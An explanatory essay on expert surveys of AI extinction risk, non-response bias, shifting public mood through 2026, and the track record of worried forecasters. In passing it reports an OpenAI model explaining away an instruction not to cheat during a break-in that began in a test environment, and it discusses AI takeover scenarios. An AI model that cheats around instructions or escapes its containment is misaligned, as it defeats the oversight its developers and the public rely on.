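Most researchers ignore surveys, and their views may differ from those of researchers who respond, which would cause non-response bias. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Suppose 45% of the participants were worried, meaning they gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. That is about the middle of the range AI Impacts found across its questions.

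If 15% of the people contacted answer a survey and 45% of those are worried, the worried respondents make up 0.15 × 0.45, or about 7%, of everyone contacted. The true share is about 7% if none of the other 85% are worried, and about 92% if all of them are. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so even a survey with thousands of replies leaves a wide gap if most people don't respond.

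| Survey | Share who answered | Result among them | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 15% | 45% worried | 7% | 92% |
| Field | 10% | 77% think researchers should be concerned | 8% | 98% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3.7% | 3.4% worry most about existential risk | 0.1% | 96% |

These bounds hold whatever the people who didn't answer think, but the extremes are very implausible. Suppose that 29 of every 100 researchers are worried and that they are twice as likely to answer as the others. They would then count double, supplying 58 of every 129 replies, or 45%. If worried researchers were instead half as likely to answer, the same 45% would mean a true share of 62%. For the true share to be only 10%, they would have to be more than seven times as likely to answer as the others.

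There is no sign of a difference that large. AI Impacts' invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which gave people with no interest in extinction a reason to take part. Of those who began answering, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were unworried, including them would lower the share of worried researchers from 45% to 38%.

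Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and women 66% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it was an email from strangers asking for more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people with less email. This seems partly right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These gaps in response rate are large enough to matter, but they are closer to twofold than sevenfold.

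Respondents who had discussed the subject at most a few times gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is the best evidence against selection bias, because these respondents can't have taken part out of a long-standing fear of AI. Most respondents weren't alarmists either, since 55% of those asked thought that concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

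Much less is known about the people who didn't respond to the London survey that produced the 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 replies from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%, and offered no payment. Grace criticises them for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The bias could go either way, since people frightened of extinction and people tired of hearing about it both had a reason to reply.

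### Should anyone ask for a probability?

Some researchers object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. His refusal is also a small example of non-response bias, because he stayed out over his opinions. Grace knows of a few similar cases. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why, and two of the twelve who gave reasons mentioned the harm they expected from such research.

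The assumption that troubled Dietterich doesn't seem to have produced the 5%. It applied only to the question about five outcomes, and the three questions about extinction had similar medians without it. Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. But the wording that came closest to naming a cause, loss of control, produced the higher median, so more detail might have raised the estimates.

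Critics also object that Open Philanthropy, the safety donor now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias. AI Impacts has also kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016, which leaves less room to adjust them toward a desired answer. But a funder can still influence which questions a survey includes, and O'Donovan and colleagues object to the choice of questions.

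Some critics argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They say the question also hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves them no room to describe the risk in their own way. Dietterich similarly doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering. Grace largely agrees about accuracy and calls the answers rough estimates. But she argues that governments rely on guesses about AI whatever they do, and that it is better to hear the guesses of well-informed people than to rely on unstated ones. Even a rough survey can also disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI fears extinction.

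The best evidence against non-response bias in the survey also supports Dietterich. If people who have hardly thought about extinction give the same 5% as everyone else, the worried haven't inflated the median, but many of the answers behind it reflect very little thought. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that machine-learning researchers in 2019 gave the worst outcome of advanced AI a median probability of 2%. Researchers in both 2016 and 2023 gave it 5%. Researchers may have thought the danger was smaller in 2019, but the median could also have moved because a few people chose one small round number over another. The surveys are good evidence that typical AI researchers don't dismiss the risk of extinction, but they aren't precise enough to show whether those researchers think it is 2%, 5% or 10%.

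## Does the mood move with the surveys and with new evidence?

Since 2022, the mood about AI risk has followed people's expectations of when very capable AI will arrive more closely than it has followed researchers' estimates of how likely that AI is to end in disaster. The evidence for this is patchy, because few surveys have repeated a question and nobody has measured the mood consistently for long. Newspaper coverage comes closest to a long record of it.

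### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and record how hopeful or gloomy it was about AI's future and whether it mentioned particular hopes and fears.

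Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, a change that the general tone did not reveal.

The amount of coverage also changed. It fell after 1987, when disappointment with AI set in, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. If the number of AI articles rises fivefold and the share about loss of control triples, readers see fifteen times as many articles about loss of control. Even if the share stayed the same, they would see five times as many and could easily mistake growing interest in AI for growing fear of it.

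Fast and Horvitz weren't sure what caused the rise in 2009. It followed both advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists discussed the risks of losing control of AI. Horvitz co-chaired that meeting, so researchers' own worries may have been contributing to the coverage well before the open letters of 2023.

The tripling is a rough figure. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI over thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three readers noticed it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

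### From 2022 to 2023

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came out between the two surveys, and public alarm rose sharply. Grace and colleagues can therefore compare answers to the same questions from before and after this change in mood, and for some questions they also have answers from 2016.

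| What researchers answered | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want AI safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
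| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

According to these figures, researchers were slightly less afraid of catastrophe after the year when alarm was most vocal than before it. The 2023 survey included a wider group of researchers, but those it added had similar opinions to the others, so the change in who was surveyed probably doesn't explain the fall.

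Their forecast of when AI would overtake people changed much more. The expected date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by one year in the previous six. Wording strongly affects such forecasts, but AI Impacts used the same wording in both surveys. Half the respondents in each survey got a format that tends to produce later dates. In 2023, even that half expected the milestone to be 34 years away, while the whole 2022 sample had expected it to be 37 years away.

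The public in 2023 may have been reacting to how near the technology seemed. It wasn't reacting to a rise in researchers' estimates of the danger, because those hadn't risen. Reacting to nearness would be reasonable, since a 5% chance of catastrophe matters more to a 40-year-old if the technology is expected in 2047 than in 2060. The public was also hearing for the first time about a worry that many researchers already had.

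Researchers' attitudes to AI safety changed most between 2016 and 2022, when the public heard little about it. The share who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by 19 points, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved. Someone who relied on the public mood would have noticed this change years late.

### The calmer stretch of 2024 and 2025

By the end of 2024, some writers thought the fear of AI had passed. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter published shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, described a "vibe shift" away from existential risk. It pointed out that Dario Amodei had warned Congress about AI and biological weapons in 2023, but in 2024 wrote an optimistic 15,000-word essay.

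The newsletter gave both evidence and politics as explanations. Deepfakes had not wrecked any major election, AI agents were too unreliable for sophisticated crimes, and many alarming laboratory results depended on contrived conditions. Governments had also set up institutes to test new models, so worried people had got some of what they wanted. The political explanation was that AI companies needed to raise money and get on with an incoming administration that cared little about safety. Investors in AI have their own reasons to prefer a calm public, but the predictions did fail.

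Another reason for calm came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and some people found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. But they warned that people who came to this view because of GPT-5 may have misunderstood the view.

Some of the most worried forecasters also became less sure that the danger was close. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the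 scenario's pace on quantifiable measures.

But the mood had calmed before most of this evidence existed, so the evidence can explain only part of the change. Politics fits the timing better, at least for company leaders, who had the most to gain from pleasing the new administration. Public fatigue fits less well. In YouGov's polls, Americans' fear of extinction faded after 2023, as you would expect from fatigue, but it was rising again by June 2025, in the middle of the lull. So the lull seems to have been mainly among commentators and people in the industry.

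An anonymous survey of researchers, repeated during those years, could have shown whether evidence or politics made their public statements calmer. If the cause was evidence, their private answers would have become calmer too, whereas politics would have changed only their public statements. The delayed AI Impacts survey from 2024 may help to settle this.

Some of the evidence for calm later weakened. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and raised their estimate from 65% to about 75%. Progress at Anthropic also seems to have sped up from around October 2025, just before the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast. Outsiders could not measure this at the time, so the mood could stay calm during rapid change inside a frontier lab.

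### The alarm of 2026

The mood had turned by February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a graph of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the latest results "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". That same month, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in their scenario. Both accounts could be right, because the scenario's pace was extremely fast and 65% of it is still fast.

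In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. News of the Hugging Face break-in frightened many people in July, but a month later Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". The public's fear and the group's steady forecasts are consistent, because a break-in is evidence about whether labs can control their models but little evidence about how soon much better models will arrive.

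On 5 November, METR published evidence about the speed of AI progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

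METR's main measurement, a combined score from many tests, showed Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who changed their minds were therefore relying partly on METR's judgement, much as people rely on expert alarm, though METR explained its methods and its uncertainty.

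Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence. Her argument is that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers by far more than two times:

1. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because some of the speed-up may have other causes.
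2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computer time for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, finding methods two to three times as fast with the same computer time takes the square of that in work, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost needed today is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's figure, although people may overestimate how much AI helps them. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

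The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

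They calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. A result this surprising should change a forecast, but it should also make forecasters suspect the measurement. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who started at 4% should then move only to about 14%. Reaching 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not. The group had other evidence too and may never have fully trusted its model, but it wrote quickly and warned of possible errors.

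OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for some time, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. If many people were catching up on old evidence, they learned less in November than the size of their alarm suggests.

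### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, gave three lectures in Toronto that month. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense needn't cause extinction.

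Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30% chance that such a system, if it existed, would take over that year.

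These figures don't show whether Christiano now thinks the danger is larger or only closer. In 2023 he put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at a little under 50%, counting from whenever someone builds powerful AI, while the new figures are for a takeover by a particular date.

The lectures publicised a judgement that he had largely formed earlier, and METR's report was not the main source of his alarm. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that the field's trajectory had been "extremely alarming over the last three to six months" to close observers. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he was already warning of a possible catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

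### The sceptics and the forecasting panel

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) in the same week as the new forecasts. They agree that AI will transform society and want better evidence about recursive self-improvement. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. A hospital with an excellent AI doctor still has to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade patients. They also want society to become more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend on alignment alone.

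Even if METR is right about Anthropic, society could have more than a year to prepare. That depends on whether a very capable AI would have to wait for people. Hospitals and offices would slow an AI that can help only through them, but they might not slow one that could break into computer systems, which is the kind Christiano's scenario requires.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the forecasts more directly, using data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's graph gave task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap was growing. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of task length based directly on the graph. It counts less against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which was not based on that graph.

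METR's next study gave both sides some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was still getting better quickly at the skills AI research needs. But models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research takes similar judgement, so people may remain a bottleneck in AI research even if AI writes all the code. However, at the current pace of improvement, a failure in November 2026 is weak evidence about what models will be able to do at the end of 2027.

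The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been far calmer in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published that June, reports when the panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform even *top* experts at virtually every task before 2028.

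The panel answered before the summer's break-ins and METR's report, and some members may since have moved their dates closer. But this can't explain most of the gap of about twenty years, because the two groups already disagreed about the speed of AI before the alarming news arrived. In April, Kokotajlo was already expecting automated coding by mid-2028. Someone following the mood in November would have heard much more about the forecasters who had just changed their minds than about the panel.

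| Period | Events | Mood | Surveys and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | Gradual progress in AI | Little public alarm | More researchers want priority for safety; median risk stays at 5% |
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and two open letters | Sharp rise in alarm | Median risk stays at 5%; date for human-level AI moves from 2060 to 2047 |
| Late 2024–2025 | Trump's election; disappointment with GPT-5 | Calmer among commentators | AI Futures Project expects automated coding 3–5 years later |
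| February–April 2026 | New results on METR's graph | "Panicked", in one news report | Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July–September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in; Coxon's resignation | Large wave of alarm | AI Futures Project's August forecast barely changes |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Renewed alarm; Christiano's warning | AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

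### Two people who changed their minds

In September 2025 the writer Nathan Young lowered his p(doom) from about 5% to about 1% in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025), a post that took about half an hour to write. Few of his reasons for becoming calmer concerned how AI systems behave. He thought revenue was spreading across many companies, which would make them easier to govern, and that the public was coming to dislike AI and would support restrictions. He also noticed that people's expected dates for human-level AI "seem to be moving backwards", which would give governments more time.

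Young was therefore using the mood as evidence. He lowered his estimate of the risk partly because the public was hostile to AI and hostile voters can restrain companies. He also lowered it because the mood among forecasters was calmer, and his post then added slightly to that calm for anyone who read it. If many people revise their estimates this way, the mood can change a lot with very little new evidence.

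The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a move in the other direction. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had put p(doom) at 5% to 15% without really believing that anything extreme would happen. The Hugging Face break-in changed that. The writer was struck that one of OpenAI's models had explained away an explicit instruction not to cheat, and that the company seemed not to know what its models were doing.

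Those are relevant facts, but the writer also credits the "vividness" of the incident and admits to reasoning largely from gut feeling. The post gives no new probability. It calls a serious loss of control the default path, yet says society will probably leave that path and the city below the writer's plane will probably still be there in fifty years. The title alone suggests a much larger change of mind.

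Time mattered a lot to both writers. Young became calmer partly because governments seemed to have longer to act. The forum writer had been counting on society having five or ten years to respond, and became frightened on realising that it might have only six months to two years. A commenter on the post reacted similarly to METR's report, which was about speed. Three people can't establish a pattern, but their reactions fit what happened in 2023, when the expected date moved while the typical estimate of the risk stayed the same.

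### Slow surveys and a noisy mood

Surveys take so long that their results can be out of date by the time they are published. On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced the findings of a survey of US national security professionals. Forty per cent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. But the survey had closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. Many respondents said they had already had to revise their predictions in the previous few months.

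The mood responds within hours, but its errors are much larger than a new survey's. The faster opinion changes, the sooner the mood becomes a better guide than an old survey. Suppose a survey measures researchers' average estimate of the risk with a typical error of 1 percentage point, and guessing that average from the mood gives a typical error of 6 points. Suppose also that the true average drifts at random, typically by 2 points a month. Squared errors add up when the errors are unrelated, so after *k* months the survey's squared error is 1 + 4*k*, compared with 36 for the mood. The survey is the better guide for almost nine months. If opinion drifts by only half a point a month, the survey remains better for more than eleven years.

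These numbers are invented, but they show why neither source is always better. A three-year-old survey may be a good guide to a field where little has changed but a poor guide to AI in 2026. Combining the two sources also makes sense. After four months in the faster case, the survey's squared error is 17, and the most accurate average gives about two-thirds of the weight to the survey and one-third to the mood.

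In practice the mood deserves less weight than this, because its errors don't cancel out. The most frightened people are the most likely to post and be quoted, so the mood usually overstates the average estimate. It is more useful for detecting change, since an observer who always hears from the same worried people can still tell when they become more worried.

Asking the same people the same question in a short survey every month or two would avoid much of this trade-off. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a standing panel. If it repeated its spring question now, the answers would show whether METR's report changed the minds of people who had expected to wait until the middle of the century.

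## Have worried experts been right before?

People who fear an AI catastrophe have often been right about how fast AI would improve. They have almost no track record on the catastrophe itself, because the dates for most of those forecasts haven't arrived. Warnings from experts in other fields have varied widely in accuracy.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a direct test began in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them until the end of October. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so on distant questions it rewarded those who best predicted the other participants'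 answers. This encouraged participants to understand one another's views but gave them little incentive to make accurate forecasts on those questions.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. "Extinction" included any collapse that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and that few people changed their minds.

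The experts weren't representative of their fields. About 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and nobody knows whether the less worried experts were more likely to leave.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

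| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Each row gives a likelihood ratio, from about 2 to nearly 4, in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. All four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one of them alone. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent.

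The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall across 38 questions, which covered AI and other subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. The experts were further off on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

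More worried forecasters were about as accurate as calmer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. This is a weak test, because someone who expects nothing dramatic will score well in quiet years whether or not a disaster is coming. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which is partly why individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue".

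The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were. The organisers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. That may be right, but the forecasts also have an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it outperforms people at nearly everything had no reason in 2022 to forecast anything unusual for 2024.

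### Right about capability

Since the tournament, AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd was also too cautious, even though he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

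Ordinary researchers did worse. In December 2024, over a thousand who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. So in this case the typical researcher, whose calm estimates the surveys record, predicted the technology's progress poorly.

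Some of the most worried people did much better. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote an essay predicting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The blog's author worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the essay with what happened.

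That later scenario, *AI 2027*, has a more mixed record. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. A year after publication, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Most capability predictions were behind schedule, while security predictions tended to come true early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's fictional AI did. The tracker concludes that risks are arriving before capabilities, but finding software flaws is also a capability, and defenders can use it.

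The biggest claims by early believers, the ones that frighten people, are still open. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It marks one claim wrong, that secret methods would give American companies a durable lead. It lists his predictions of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 and superintelligence in the 2030s as pending.

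Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, doubts that the successes show forecasting skill. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026) he argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* repeat what engineers and executives say they will build, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts". A company that plans a better model and raises enough money will often produce one. Todd's results fit this rather well. He reckons that a person who took whatever company leaders promised within six months, and expected it in six to 18 months instead, would have done pretty well. A forecast that is correct for this reason can still be useful. But no company has published a plan to lose control of its models, so skill at reading company plans doesn't help predict whether that will happen.

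### Does being right about capability count?

Nathan Lambert grants that the early believers were right about AI's progress, but he does not accept that this makes their next forecast more credible, by which he mainly means recursive self-improvement. In Interconnects, he predicts that AI will become superhuman at more things, as it has at mathematics, but stay weak in intuition and creativity. He treats extinction as a separate matter and thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he would debate the odds of an AI-caused cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

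Some early believers in human-level AI aren't afraid of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since the 1990s that it will arrive by 2029, and he looks forward to it. If it arrives by then, his record will look as good as any pessimist's, so we can't use their records to judge who is right about what happens afterwards.

Worried experts reply, with good reason, that capability is one of the premises of their argument, because AI can't overpower humanity unless it is extremely capable. For years, many sceptics rejected the argument because they doubted this premise. If the worried experts were right about the premise that most people found hardest to accept, anyone who rejected the conclusion because of that premise should now take the conclusion more seriously.

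Estimates of AI risk depend on what a person already believed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a second project by the same institute, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument in the spring of 2023. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet both groups expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%.

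So these sceptics already expected such AI this century. If there is no risk without it, a sceptic who went from 90% sure it was coming to certain should raise the 0.12% estimate by only a ninth, to about 0.13%. The sceptics disagreed with the worried group about what would follow: how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

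Those 405 years suggest a better form of the reply. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption has done badly in AI since 2022. People who relied on it to dismiss fast progress should trust it less when they use it to dismiss catastrophe. The assumption has still held in some cases. Green hydrogen is still expensive, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect from AI on employment or GDP by now. The technology changed quickly but the society around it did not, and a catastrophe depends on both.

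### Recombinant DNA: an alarm that eased

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some became frightened of their own experiments. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about moving genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins or cancer-causing viruses into new hosts. They feared creating "infectious DNA elements whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest work, and their colleagues largely observed it.

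In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists, along with lawyers, journalists and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Berg (1995) recalls that they had few data to go on and agreed to resume under strict guidelines, despite outspoken opposition from some prominent participants. The US National Institutes of Health then issued similar guidelines. These were meant to match the precautions to the guessed danger, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them.

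The fear of recombinant DNA faded after tests suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. The authorities began to relax the rules within a few years. Biologists have since done millions of these experiments without any documented public health disaster, and the technique is used to make human insulin for diabetics. Since no disaster followed when the rules were loosened, the precautions probably weren't what had prevented one earlier.

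The biologists had said, correctly, that they didn't know what would happen, so it would be unfair to call this a false alarm. Their alarm was useful because it responded to evidence, which the public's was slower to do. The fiercest public arguments, with hearings and angry town meetings, came after Asilomar, when the scientists had already agreed to go back to work. Someone who judged the danger by the intensity of public argument would have been most frightened at about the time the experts were calming down.

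AI researchers are in a harder position than the biologists were. The biologists could fairly test whether a bacterium can spread by putting a weakened one in a sealed room. AI labs also test their models in closed environments, but the Hugging Face break-in began in one. And the biologists could stop because there were few of them and hardly any money was at stake yet.

### Climate science: experts who understated

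Climate scientists are the standard example of experts whose warnings the public should have heeded sooner. They warned that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would heat the planet. Governments signed treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but worldwide emissions kept growing, and the temperature rose roughly as the scientists had projected. Their forecast could be properly tested because the world didn't do enough to prevent the warming.

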